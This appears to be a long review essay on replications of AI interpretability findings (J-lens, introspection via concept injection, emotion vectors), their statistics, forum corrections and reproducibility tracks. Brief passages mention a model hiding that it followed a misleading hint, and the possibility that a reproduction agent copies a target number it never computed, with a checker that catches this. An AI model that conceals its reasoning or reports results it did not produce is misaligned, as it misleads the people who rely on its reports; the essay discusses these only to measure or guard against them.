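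The LessWrong post *small models have a global workspace* reports a fairer test of GPT-2, using the paper's own experiment. Its writer ran Anthropic's code unchanged on free hardware and set the thresholds in advance. The test counted only the two-step questions each model answered correctly. For the two GPT-2 models, the J-lens showed the intermediate step in 13 of 22 cases, so it does seem to read something in GPT-2, but swapping that step never produced the matching new answer. The same swap worked in 3 of 8 cases in Qwen3 0.6B, 11 of 28 in Qwen3 1.7B and 18 of 37 in the base version of Qwen3 1.7B.

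These samples are small, but the difference is unlikely to be luck. If swaps worked equally often in GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, all three successes would fall among Qwen's eight cases only about 1.4% of the time. Better performance on two-step questions doesn't explain the difference either, because Qwen3 0.6B answered only 9% correctly, compared with 17% for GPT-2 medium.

The writer concludes that modern pretraining matters and size doesn't. The conclusion about size doesn't follow, because both GPT-2 models are smaller than every Qwen model tested. Testing GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, would help separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. The post also lists no answer swaps, the comparison that changed the interpretation of Nanda's result.

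Architecture may explain part of the pattern. The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2 and very badly on some other models, such as GPT-Neo. If a model represents words in much the same way at every layer, the J-lens has little to correct. That could explain equal performance on GPT-2, but not why the J-lens did so much worse than the logit lens, so a poor fit is probably still part of the explanation.

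### Routine tasks without the J-space

The claim that routine tasks can bypass the J-space has replicated least well outside Claude. *JLence*, a reimplementation that runs on a Mac, covers two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 2 models and reports reproducing five of six findings, all but this one. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude was working on a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French but still continued the passage in Spanish. In the three models *JLence* tested this way, the swap made the continuation French as well.

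*JLence*'s results from removing the J-space are harder to interpret. Removing 40 J-space directions from Gemma 2 9B lowered scores by 35.6% on multi-step reasoning and 17.4% on routine tasks. Removing a random set of directions of the same size lowered them by 31.8% and 42.9%. *JLence* treats this as a failure because reasoning suffered about equally in both cases. However, removing the J-space hurt reasoning twice as much as routine tasks, while removing the random set hurt routine tasks more. That difference is in the direction the paper predicts, and testing more random sets would show whether it is reliable.

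To test whether the J-lens was useful, one LessWrong commenter measured how well it detected when Qwen2.5 7B had followed a misleading hint without saying so. It scored 0.746 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. Counting the words in the prompts scored 0.690, and the lens didn't beat that by the margin the commenter had set in advance. The lens was therefore detecting a real signal, but the test didn't show that it was better than a method that needs far less compute.

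### Mistakes that look like noise

Some disagreements could come from the code. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong attempts that all gave plausible numbers. Only a comparison with a published lens revealed the errors. Reading the wrong side of a layer gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, which is only slightly worse than sampling noise, since two correct fits of the same Olmo model on different sets of 25 prompts had a similarity of 0.987.

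Cosine similarity is also a misleading measure here. Much of what a layer contains passes straight through the residual stream, so for any direction v

Jᵀv = v + (J − I)ᵀv

and the first term is the same in every model. As a result, a randomly initialised Olmo scored 0.509 against the trained one. After the writer subtracted v, the score fell to 0.008.

Some differences are choices rather than mistakes, though. The Olmo notes present their settings (second-to-last layer, four skipped positions) as the correct ones, and Nanda's team made the same choices. But the notes to *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, which also follow Anthropic's code, list the final layer as the default target and 16 skipped positions. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial whose lens for Qwen3.5 0.8B took about 11 hours to fit on a laptop, also uses the final layer. Since skipping more positions changed the GPT-2 ranks so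 much, two teams could run correct code and get quite different lenses.

Checks can go wrong too. *JLence* tests its Jacobians by making a small change to the model's state and measuring the effect. On Gemma 2 9B, the error rose from 0.5% to 33% as the change shrank from 0.1 to 0.001, although a smaller change should give a more accurate answer. The model's activations are so large that rounding swamps the effect of a very small change, so testing only the smallest change would have wrongly suggested a bug in the lens.

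## What a small experiment can and cannot show

A 2026 LessWrong post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, reports 400 failed attempts to get that model to detect and name an injected concept. All 400 trials used the same two concepts at a single layer, so the result is much weaker evidence about the model than 400 failures across many concepts and layers would be.

### Zero hits in 400 trials

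The author wanted to know whether Lindsey's result on Claude holds for large assistant models in general, and chose the largest open Llama as the nearest match. The full model doesn't fit on a machine with eight H100s, so the author ran a version compressed to 8 bits per parameter. At $3 per card, the machine would cost $24 an hour. The design was

2 concepts × 5 strengths × 2 prompts × 20 trials = 400

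The author injected the concepts "love" and "all caps" (text in capital letters) at strengths of 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18. The author chose layer 84 of 126 partly because Lindsey's best layer in Claude was about two-thirds of the way through. Hits were scored by Lindsey's criteria. There were no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection.

At low strengths the model wrote normally and didn't bring up the concept. At high strengths it produced strings of "caps caps caps". The switch came at a strength of about 11 for "all caps" and lower for "love". Trying finer steps around that point, and layers 70, 90 and 100, still produced no hits.

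The post lists four possible weaknesses. Compression may have disturbed the activations, the injection software may differ from Anthropic's, and the experiment used only two concepts. The author also didn't look for "gate" features like those that Macar and colleagues found holding back reports in Gemma. The list omits the choice of layers, which may matter more than any of these.

### How much 400 trials are worth

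If each trial were independent and succeeded with probability p, the chance of no hits in n trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 400 trials this is about 0.75%, far below the 20% that Lindsey reported for Claude.

But the trials were not independent. Twenty trials with the same vector, strength and prompt differ only in the random choice of words. If the "love" vector doesn't work in Llama, all 200 trials that use it will fail. At the extreme, each concept either works or doesn't, and then the experiment has a sample of two. The bound on the share of concepts that work is

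1 − 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 78%

so the result would be compatible with three-quarters of all concepts working.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. A standard formula converts clustered trials into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per concept (200) and ρ is the share of the variation in success that comes from differences between concepts. The experiment is equivalent to 400 independent trials if ρ = 0, but only two if ρ = 1. Even ρ = 0.1 reduces the number to about 19, which raises the bound to roughly 15%. It isn't possible to estimate ρ from data without a single hit, but in other models success differed a lot between concepts, as it did between "programming" and "bread" in Qwen2.5-Coder.

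The choice of strengths reduces the number further. Strengths 12, 15 and 18 were above the point where the text broke down, so 240 of the trials had little chance of giving a coherent answer. With only the other 160, the bound would be 1.9% even if every trial were independent.

Testing 400 randomly chosen concepts once each would have taken about the same compute and justified the 0.75% bound, at least for the average success rate at that layer and strength. Each extra concept adds little compute, because Lindsey's method needs only one more short prompt to get its vector.

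Lindsey ran 50 trials at each combination of layer and strength, drawing concepts at random from a list of 50 words. Neither "love" nor "all caps" is on that list, so the 20% figure is not quite the right benchmark for these two concepts. "All caps" comes from a set of examples that Lindsey describes as cherry-picked. If anything, both should have been easier than average, since Claude did best with abstract nouns and seemed to do well with emotionally charged concepts.

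### Looking in the wrong layers

The 821-concept study by Lederman and Mahowald included the same Llama model as the 0-of-400 post. The model reported injections most often at layer 30 (24% of the way through the network) and least often at layer 70. Even if "30" meant 30% of the depth, that would be layer 38, still well before layer 70, the earliest layer tested in the post. The post therefore tested only the part of the network where the larger study also found little.

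The larger study's rates are higher than the post's scoring would give, because it used a lenient judge and excluded incoherent answers. Even if its 0.7% rate of correct names at layer 80 applied to the post without adjustment, the 160 usable trials would produce about one hit on average, and none 32% of the time. A stricter judge would make zero hits even more likely. The null result is therefore not far from what we would expect at those layers based on the positive study.

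A much smaller experiment could have been more informative at layer 30, where the rate of correct names was 12.9%. Forty trials, each with a different concept, would produce no correct names only 0.4% of the time if every answer were coherent, or 7% of the time if half were.

The null result supports a narrower claim. If "love" and "all caps" worked at layer 84 as often as the average concept did in Claude, 20 trials at a suitable strength would all fail only about 1.2% of the time. So the layer that worked best in Claude does not seem to work for these two concepts in the compressed Llama, which is useful to anyone planning to copy Lindsey's settings. The post goes further and concludes that the result falsifies the idea that large assistant models in general can introspect. The author suspects that Anthropic's way of training Claude's character makes the difference and calls this view "weakly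 held", but a test of the early layers should still come before an explanation based on training.

### How far a result should change belief

The value of a null result depends on statistical power, the probability that the test would have detected the effect if it existed. Let π be the belief that the effect is real before the experiment, w the power and α the false-positive rate. After a null result, Bayes' rule gives

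P(real | null) = π(1 − w) / [π(1 − w) + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

and after a positive one

P(real | positive) = πw / [πw + (1 − π)α]

With a false-positive rate of 5%, these formulas give:

| Belief before | Power | Belief after a null | Belief after a positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 46% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 95% |
| 10% | 20% | 9% | 31% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 67% |

A null result from a test with 20% power should hardly change anyone's mind. A positive result from the same test is more informative, but even then a surprising claim is still more likely to be false than true.

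Power refers to a specific hypothesis, so the same experiment can be a strong test of one claim and a weak test of another. The 400 trials had high power to detect a Claude-like success rate for "love" at layer 84, but much less power to detect whether Llama can name injected concepts at some layer. If the latter power is 20%, which is a guess, someone who started out 50% confident that Llama can do this should be 46% confident after a null result.

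A team can estimate power before running anything. If false alarms never occur, the number of independent trials needed for a 90% chance of at least one hit is

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

which gives 11 trials for a true rate of 20%, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. Stating the smallest detectable effect also helps readers interpret a null, as when Jacopin reported that the patching test on rhymes could detect a change of 1.4%.

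### Nine passes out of eleven

Weak confirmations are harder to spot than weak nulls because they usually look like good news. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) describes directions for 171 emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each direction is the model's average activation over stories about that emotion, minus the average for all the emotions. The directions correlated with which activities Claude preferred, and steering with them changed those preferences.

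Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B. Generating 205,200 stories took about 16 hours on two graphics cards. The post calls the work a reproduction, though it is really a generalisation test. Hong scored the result against 11 criteria and reports that it met 9, although the post's own table shows ten passes and one failure. Six of the criteria show what the total conceals:

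| Criterion | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion's name is among the 20 tokens its vector favours most | 20 of 171 | 57 |
| Best-matching vector fits a scenario that implies an emotion | 8 of 12 | 9 |
| Vector's activity is correlated with preferences | 5 of 171 | 139 |
| Gap in preference between kinds of activity | 200 points | 689 |
| Steering effects are correlated with those earlier correlations, ignoring the sign | 0.4 | 0.962 |
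| Steering moves preferences in the expected direction | 25 of 35 | 3 |

The first three results are good evidence that Llama has similar emotion directions. The fourth shows only that Llama prefers some activities to others, which would be true whether or not the emotion vectors represented emotions.

The fifth is a pass, but its result is the opposite of the original finding. In Claude, emotions that went with liking an activity also made the model like it more when researchers steered with them, with a correlation of 0.85. In Llama the correlation was −0.962. Hong counts this as a pass because the criterion ignores the sign, and says that it confirms "robust causal structure". The result suggests that steering had an orderly effect, but it can't confirm the original finding about the direction of that effect.

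The effects in Llama were also tiny. The preference scores are Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" raised Claude's ratings for the steered activities by an average of 212 points, enough to turn an even choice between two activities into a 77% preference. Steering with "content" in Llama lowered the ratings by 4.6 points, which turns an even choice into 49.3%. Hong attributes the difference in size to Llama's range of ratings, which is 3.6 times narrower. But dividing Claude's 212 points by 3.6 still leaves 59, about 13 times the size of the Llama effect.

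Hong suggests that the sign reversed because Llama's safety training makes it respond more negatively to unsafe activities when researchers steer it with positive emotions. However, an earlier run on the same model, with 30 emotions and 1,500 stories, had the expected sign for all ten emotions tested, with a correlation of 0.868. The safety training was the same both times, so something in the set-up must also have made a difference. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show how far any disturbance moves the ratings.

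That earlier run also compared six open models, and Hong continued with the one that did best. This is a reasonable way to choose a model for further study, but it means the full result probably overstates how well the method works on small open models in general.

More data also helped. Llama matched 6 of the 12 scenarios in the small run and 9 in the full one. A lack of data could have contributed to the negative result in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), which reports that Anthropic's method did not arrange emotions by pleasantness in small models. That paper used 20 emotions, with ten stories or three passages for each. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found the arrangement in two small open models. Its correlations with pleasantness, 0.76 and 0.83, are the highest for each model across the several layers and two sets of stories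 it tried.

### Choosing the layer, strength, prompt and judge

Reporting the best of many settings makes chance results more likely. If a team tries ten independent settings, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If a team tests ten layers at a 5% significance threshold and no real effect exists, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. A positive result in any layer would then raise a 50% prior to only 71%, even if a real effect were certain to show up. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the true false positive rate is often lower, but readers can't estimate it without knowing what the team tried.

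Original studies face the same problem. Suppose Claude's true success rate had been 10% at every layer and strength, and Lindsey had tested ten layers at four strengths, with 50 trials per combination. The best of the 40 combinations would have reached 20% or more about 63% of the time. That is probably not what happened, because a separate run with a slightly different prompt gave 18%. Still, 10 successes in 50 trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%, so a replication that finds 12% doesn't contradict the original.

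Small choices in an experiment can greatly change its result. In one of Jacopin's tests on Qwen3-0.6B, replacing a single injected feature made the target word's probability rise 33,860-fold instead of 3.5-fold, though still only to 0.9%.

Differences in prompt length can also mislead. Lederman and Mahowald first argued that Qwen had some direct access to its own state, because it reported injections in itself much more often than in another model, by up to 51 percentage points. But the prompt about the other model was longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, it reported injections in the early layers about as rarely as it did for the other model, so they lost confidence in their first interpretation.

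The judge's instructions define what counts as a success, and the choice of denominator can change the success rate just as much. If 300 of 1,000 answers are coherent and 30 of those name the right concept, the rate is 10% among coherent answers but 3% across all trials.

One way to limit this freedom is to copy the original settings. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the emotion study on Gemma 2 27B, using every setting that Anthropic had disclosed. A table shows which settings came from the original and which Hollowell chose, and Hollowell tuned none of them to make Gemma agree with Claude. In Gemma, the main axis of the emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

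For arousal, or how intense an emotion is, the correlation was 0.67, almost the same as Claude's 0.66. But Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated, because the result held only with all 171 emotions and only in later layers. This is much stricter than accepting a correlation with the wrong sign, though Hollowell set no numerical pass marks in advance. Hollowell also tested the token embeddings alone, before the first layer, and found correlations of 0.48 for pleasantness and 0.18 for arousal, so the layers after them contribute more to arousal than to pleasantness.

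Copying the original study's settings makes agreement more convincing, but a failure may only mean that those settings don't suit the new model. The 0-of-400 post copied Lindsey's relative depth and may have missed the layers that matter in Llama. With a new model, it is better to search for good settings using one set of concepts, then test those settings unchanged on different concepts. The search can be wide as long as the final test uses fresh data.

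### What a small replication should report

- The exact claim under test, and whether the model, data and code are the same as in the original.
- The result that would count as a failure, including the expected direction of the effect, written down before the main run.
- The smallest effect the design could detect, with the number of separate concepts or prompts as well as the number of trials.
- Every model, layer, strength and prompt the team tried, including in pilot runs, and how it chose the final ones.
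- A positive control, such as a setting at which others have found the effect, to show that the code can detect it.
- Results with no intervention and with random vectors of the same size.
- The judge's instructions and the raw answers, with hits as a share of all trials and of coherent ones.
- Absolute effect sizes alongside any ratios and correlations.
- The numerical precision, with a check of its effect. Hollowell compared 16-bit and 32-bit emotion vectors and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. The author of the 0-of-400 post could have run a smaller Llama in both 8-bit and 16-bit format.

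## Blogs and forums: how corrections and errors spread

Much of the argument about introspection took place on personal blogs and on LessWrong, where professional researchers and amateurs comment on each other's posts. Anthropic had published the original study on its own site, so critics had no journal to send a reply to. A replication on one or two models is also often too short for a paper but about the right length for a post, and readers can respond within hours.

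### Eight months from claim to conference

The introspection claim is a good case for measuring delays because most of the steps have exact dates.

| Date | Event | Days after the original |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | Lindsey's study appears on Anthropic's site | 0 |
| 30 October | A LessWrong post links to it, and readers start to comment | 1 |
| 21 December | vgel posts a replication on an open model | 53 |
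| 28 December | Godet answers vgel with a new experiment | 60 |
| 5 January 2026 | Lindsey's study reaches a preprint server | 68 |
| 24 March | vgel and colleagues announce a paper based on the post | 146 |
| July | ICML, a large machine-learning conference, includes that paper | about 250 |

vgel's was the first widely read replication, although Godet's sceptical test on Mistral 22B was already online by then. Readers therefore had a replication, an objection to it and a new experiment before the original was available as an ordinary preprint.

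The six months between vgel's post and the conference were not all spent waiting for reviewers. vgel wrote the post between jobs and then joined a research group, Alignment of Complex Systems. With three colleagues, vgel extended the work from two concepts to nine and partly repeated it on two larger models. The title also became more specific. The post was called "Small Models Can Introspect, Too", while the paper by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues has the subtitle "Models Can Detect Prior Concept Injections". (ICML's listing doesn't specify whether the paper was in the main conference or a workshop, where review is usually lighter.)

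### What comments can add

Within a week of vgel's post, Godet had objected to it, received a reply and run a new experiment. Godet argued that steering adds noise, which pushes the model away from a confident "no" on any question. vgel replied that the steering was off by the time the model answered, and that the effect depended on the steering strength. At a strength of 500, the model said "yes" about half the time even to control questions, but it did not at the strength of 20 used in the post.

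Another commenter asked why vgel reported the effects in percentage points instead of logits, which would allow a fairer comparison between questions with different starting probabilities. The later announcement of the paper gives its main effect in both units.

Godet had suggested asking the model something it couldn't get right through noise alone, such as where in the prompt the injection was, and then published this test as *Introspection via localization* (2025). The model reads five sentences, one of which receives the injection, and must complete a statement saying which one. Gemma 3 27B got 98% at its best layer, compared with 20% for guessing, though on only 50 predictions. Godet, who had been sceptical and hadn't expected the test to work on such small models, wrote that the result had "updated me quite a bit".

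Godet wrote in the post that high accuracy on this task cannot be faked. A commenter then ran a control that suggests it can. When asked which sentence was abstract, Qwen2.5 14B picked the injected sentence at least as often as when asked about the injection. Many of the vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so the injection may have made the sentence seem more abstract. Godet took this result as further evidence that the model notices the injection, and reported that when asked which sentence it preferred, the model picked the injected one only at chance.

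We would expect both results if the model registers something odd about the sentence without representing that anyone has altered its activations. But Godet's stronger reading has spread beyond the original thread. In January, Godet offered the test in a comment on *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, writing that a correct answer must imply "genuine access to its internal states". Someone who reads only that comment or the main text of Godet's post won't see the control.

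Comments can also raise conceptual objections early. Under the LessWrong link to Lindsey's study, one reader compared an injection to a tap on the shoulder, arguing that noticing the tap doesn't show that a person can also sense their own heartbeat. Singh and colleagues tested a version of this objection in their paper.

The exchange under the 0-of-400 post was shorter. The post's author suspected that introspection depends on how Anthropic trains Claude. A commenter who wrote *Introspection or entropy?* asked how that fitted with the entropy account, in which steering makes any yes-or-no answer less certain. The post's author liked the account but pointed out that a study without any Anthropic models can't test a claim about Anthropic's training. The post's author thought the decisive experiment would be to run the mismatch test on Claude, injecting one concept and asking about another.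 Both agreed that only Anthropic could do it.

The exchange was useful because two authors with different explanations found, in only a few sentences, an experiment that bears on both. But the experiment would be less decisive than they thought. If Claude said "yes" mainly when the question named the right concept, that would be strong evidence against the entropy account. If it said "yes" equally often when the question named the wrong concept, that would fit the entropy account and content-agnostic detection equally well.

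The commenter also argued that large open models have about the same false-alarm rate as Claude Opus 4.1, and that this is evidence they behave alike. This evidence is weak because Claude's rate was zero, and a model can get zero by always answering "no".

Neither of them raised the choice of layers, which is probably the post's main weakness. The 0-of-400 author cites Lederman and Mahowald, but describes their paper only as a replication on large open-source models and doesn't mention that one of those models was Llama 3.1 405B. Lederman and Mahowald had found the strongest effect at layer 30, and a test there wouldn't need Anthropic's help. The post's author published the code, the raw judged answers and instructions for running the model on rented GPUs, so anyone who can pay for the rental could repeat the test with a different layer and more concepts.

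People reuse code that others post. For example, Lederman and Mahowald built their study on a codebase Parikh shared in 2025 and took the five steering strengths for Qwen from the same work.

Blogs also carry null results that would be hard to publish elsewhere. ostegm started a blog to learn interpretability by trying to replicate Anthropic's findings on open models and asking readers for feedback. A later post describes 11 SAE features that became active when Gemma 3 4B detected an injection. Removing all 11 didn't reduce detection, and activating them without an injection didn't produce false reports.

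ostegm concludes that the features go along with detection but don't cause it. That is reasonable for those 11 features by themselves, but they could still be a small part of a larger mechanism. That would fit the many weak "evidence carriers" that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reported in the larger Gemma 3 27B. ostegm's null result is too small for a paper, but it could save the next person from trying the same thing.

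### What nobody has to check

Nobody has to approve a post's title, so writers can easily overstate their results. The 0-of-400 author wrote in the title that introspection "does not replicate" on Llama, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. People who report positive results do this too. vgel declared that small models can introspect, but the model tested still denied the injection in its ordinary answers unless the prompt included a long explanation. Godet objected in the comments that such a strong claim requires very strong evidence.

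The 0-of-400 post also contains a factual error that a reviewer might have caught. Its author wrote that Macar and colleagues had improved detection "on Anthropic models", but they studied open-source models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and OLMo 3.1 32B). The confusion is understandable, because the work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and two Anthropic researchers advised it. The post's author seems to have known this at some point, because a footnote correctly describes the result as evidence about open models.

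The error matters because it hides a counterexample. The author who reported the 0-of-400 result suggested that Anthropic's training may have weakened the "gate" features that suppress reports of an injection, which would explain why Claude passed and Llama failed. But Google trained Gemma 3 27B, which has these gates and still reports many injections. So Anthropic's training can't be necessary for detection, although it might still help a model name the concept.

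The author also treated the gates as if they might be the same as the direction associated with refusing requests. Macar and colleagues got their large improvement by removing that direction, and the gates still responded to injections as usual afterwards, which suggests the two are at least partly separate. Neither mistake seems to have spread beyond the post, but no one raised them in the exchange below it.

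Mistakes in code are harder for readers to spot than mistakes in prose, and AI now writes much of the code. The beginner who tested the J-lens on GPT-2 used AI for all the code, but also ran several checks that would have exposed common bugs. More experienced people use AI too. Jacopin credits Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with help on the analysis scripts and on drafting the paper. Knowing which checks to run matters more than whether AI was used, but readers usually can't tell from a post whether the researcher knew.

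Forum rules mostly concern AI-written text, so they don't address this problem. LessWrong's earlier policy barred first-time writers from including any AI-written text. In 2026 LessWrong introduced special blocks where all users must put such text, and moderators began automatically rejecting posts by established users as well as newcomers when a detector scores the post above a threshold. The rule appears to exempt code.

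The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, had asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed it unnecessarily, while others opened low-effort AI-generated posts by claiming to have edited them substantially. In July the moderators decided to try labelling posts automatically, using scores from Pangram, an AI-text detector they had found remarkably accurate.

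These rules probably spare readers many poor posts. They also hinder replications, because a researcher with a sound experiment and little time to write it up might ask an AI to draft the post. A researcher who co-wrote Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained in a LessWrong comment that the 2026 rule would have required an AI label on several of their widely read posts, and that readers may ignore posts with that label. A post in the author's own words can also pass the detector even if the code behind it steered the wrong layer.

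### Replicators who corrected themselves

Some of the most useful corrections came from the replicators. Jacopin discovered that the code behind an earlier paper had read the wrong activations, and added an erratum to that paper's second version. Jacopin also describes a control for the patching experiment that swapped identical states between the two poems, which should have changed nothing. An early version of the code failed it, exposing another bug.

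Jacopin changed the paper's main conclusion after review. The first version said that the small models improvise their rhymes. Anonymous reviewers for a reproducibility track objected that failing to find a plan doesn't show that none exists, and Jacopin now writes that they "were right". The revised paper still presents improvisation as the simplest explanation, but no longer as a finding.

The reviewers also questioned the experiment's statistical power. In the first version, Jacopin had the models write whole lines with only one prompt and 20 lines per condition. With so few lines, an effect anywhere below 40% could have looked like no effect. Jacopin reran the experiment with 8,640 lines in total and found that the injected word nearly always appeared at the start of the line, which Jacopin says would have gone unnoticed if a reviewer hadn't asked about power. Steering had seemed to make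 Llama rhyme less often in the first version, but in the larger run the drop was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

A question about statistical power would also have helped the 0-of-400 post, which mentioned the small number of concepts more as a possible source of bad luck than as a limit on what the experiment could detect. One comparison can't show that reviewers are better than commenters in general, but it does show what a reader can contribute when asked to look for weaknesses.

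Lederman and Mahowald lost confidence in their claim that Qwen had direct access to its own state after they ran a follow-up experiment with a long prompt about Qwen itself. They also tried the reverse, a short prompt that asked Qwen whether a second character, called Chat, had received an injection. Qwen reported injections in Chat much more often than it had reported them in another model under a long prompt, but still often less than it reported them in itself. This gives the original interpretation some support, but they decided that the results were too sensitive to wording, and the two-character format too unfamiliar, to justify their earlier confidence. An appendix presents both experiments and explains why they changed their minds.

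### Who sees the correction

That revision came about two weeks after vgel and colleagues summarised the earlier version on LessWrong. They wrote that Lederman and Mahowald found evidence for direct access, and illustrated the idea with the difference between feeling drunk and inferring it from a spinning room. The summary was accurate at the time, but the post has no note about the revision, so anyone who relies on it will get an interpretation that Lederman and Mahowald no longer hold with confidence.

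Nobody seems to have measured whether failed replications in interpretability generally reach fewer people than the claims they test. LessWrong votes allow a rough comparison for introspection. The link to Lindsey's study appeared in an audio feed reserved for posts that moderators have selected or that have at least 125 points. vgel's replication received 122 points, the announcement of the later paper 98, and the post about Macar and colleagues' paper 76. A replication can therefore attract considerable interest, but all three posts reported positive results, so the votes don't show how a null result would have done. Votes also depend on how well known the author is.

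Newsletters can spread an initial claim much further than the forum. In July 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called Anthropic's J-lens work "a major advance in our understanding of LLMs" in his newsletter post *No Space Like J-Space*. He goes through the paper's experiments and repeatedly uses the word "establish" for their findings. One of the claims he treats as established, that routine tasks can bypass the J-space, later proved to be among the hardest to reproduce on open models. The failed test on GPT-2 didn't appear until September.

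The same newsletter also quoted a commentator called antra, who praised the research but argued that the lens can show only things the model could put into words. Influences on style or tone may slightly shift the probabilities of thousands of words without making any one stand out. antra also pointed out that the researchers fitted the lens on sequences of 128 tokens, so it may miss processes that occur only in longer texts. Subscribers learned about these limits along with the claim, but they would have had to look for the later replications themselves.

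Press coverage can also emphasise a study's caveats over its strongest claim. An article on Lindsey's study was headlined *LLMs show a “highly unreliable” capacity to describe their own internal processes*. The quoted words are Lindsey's own caveat, and the article adds that failures of introspection "remain the norm". Its readers would have been less surprised by a failed replication than readers who had seen only the title of vgel's post.

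LessWrong does help corrections reach readers by listing, below each post, later posts that link to it. Someone who reads Godet's localisation test can use the list to find the newer papers. But the list misses corrections that don't link back, and it doesn't help people who read the original on Anthropic's site or in a newsletter. A dated note at the top of the old post would be more reliable. LessWrong's moderators did something similar with their first policy on AI writing, which now opens with a link to the rule that replaced it.

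## Reproducibility tracks and replication by AI agents

Small teams that want a replication reviewed before publication can submit it to a reproducibility track. Two such tracks suited interpretability work in 2026, one at a specialist workshop and one at a large machine-learning conference. That year, people used AI agents to produce thousands of reproductions, far more than either track could review.

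### Two tracks for small teams

BlackboxNLP (2026), an annual workshop on interpreting language models, ran a Reproducibility Challenge with four themes:

- Baselines: tune the original comparisons properly, or add stronger or deliberately trivial ones.
- Ablation: remove parts of a method, using the original code, to see which parts produce the result.
- Generalisability: try other models, tasks or tools, such as NNsight and NDIF.
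- Evaluation: add other metrics, or ask people whether the method is useful in practice.

The comparison of SAE probes with logistic regression would fit the first theme, and the Amsterdam team's rerun of *Competition of Mechanisms* partly fits the third, because it added a Llama model. The organisers cite the dead-salmon paper among their reasons for the challenge, and say that such work is valuable but often too narrow to find a venue. They encourage negative results, though they say the focus is "not on questioning the validity of prior work, but on enriching it". This understates how much the results could challenge prior work, since a strong random baseline can invalidate the original claim.

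According to BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026), entries could be up to six pages long and went through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. But the field is small, and three of the organisers wrote *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, which the challenge page presents as an encouraging example.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) began in 2018 and covers all of machine learning. In 2026 it became an official track of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) requires that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accept a paper first, after which the MLRC committee checks only whether it fits the track. Authors could register a paper while TMLR was still reviewing it or nominate one after acceptance, and the journal's area chairs could also nominate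 papers.

The track accepts reproductions of work published since 2025 in top machine-learning conferences and journals. Read literally, this rule excludes Anthropic's study of the Dallas prompt and rhyme planning, which the company published on its own site. BlackboxNLP asked more loosely for "established interpretability results", so it may be a better venue for a reproduction of that study.

MLRC (2026) accepted 16 papers for presentation in Sydney on 10 December. At least four are about interpretability. Two teams with no authors in common reproduced the same paper on bilinear MLPs, a simplified type of MLP that researchers can analyse directly from its weights. One of these reproductions won an Outstanding Paper Award. The other two papers are about CLIP, a model that links images with text.

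### What review adds, and what it misses

Entries to the BlackboxNLP challenge were due on 30 July, and decisions were due 40 days later, on 8 September. The workshop followed in late October. NeurIPS asked authors to register by 4 June for a TMLR decision by 30 September, which suggests the organisers expected review to take up to about four months. On LessWrong, the exchange between Godet and vgel took about a week.

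Authors who wait for review get readers who have agreed to look for weaknesses, as Jacopin's reviewers did with the rhyme study. But reviewers seldom run the code. Few volunteers have time to study an unfamiliar codebase, as Iversen, Nasri and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, which won MLRC's Best Paper Award.

In one study, AI agents compared 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers with their code. The agents couldn't retrieve code for 13 of the papers. In the other 87, they reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper, and they found code that produced every result they traced in only 8% of cases. Eleven researchers then checked 120 of these findings and judged two wrong and another ten trivial. This suggests that most of the agents' findings were sound, but the check didn't measure how many problems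 the agents missed.

### How an agent reproduces a paper

An audit of this kind mostly compares a paper with its code, while reproducing a result means running the experiment. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents reproduce results in *RECLAIM*, using 100 NeurIPS papers from across machine learning. For each paper, they chose one target number in advance, from the experiment that takes the fewest resources and still supports the main claim. One target was 79.42% accuracy on an image-classification test.

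The agent receives the paper's source text, any supplement, links to any materials the authors released, and a description of the result to reproduce that omits the exact settings. It works at a command line, where it installs software, writes or repairs code, and runs experiments within a fixed GPU time limit. It then reports what it ran and whether it concluded that the result reproduced.

An agent that knows the target could print it without running the experiment, so a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, traces each number in the report back to the run that produced it. A copied or hard-coded number scores zero. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the model's scores, and their verdicts agreed fairly well with the model's (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

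| What the paper's authors released | What the agent had to do | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then run the experiment | 27% |
| No code, but public data | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

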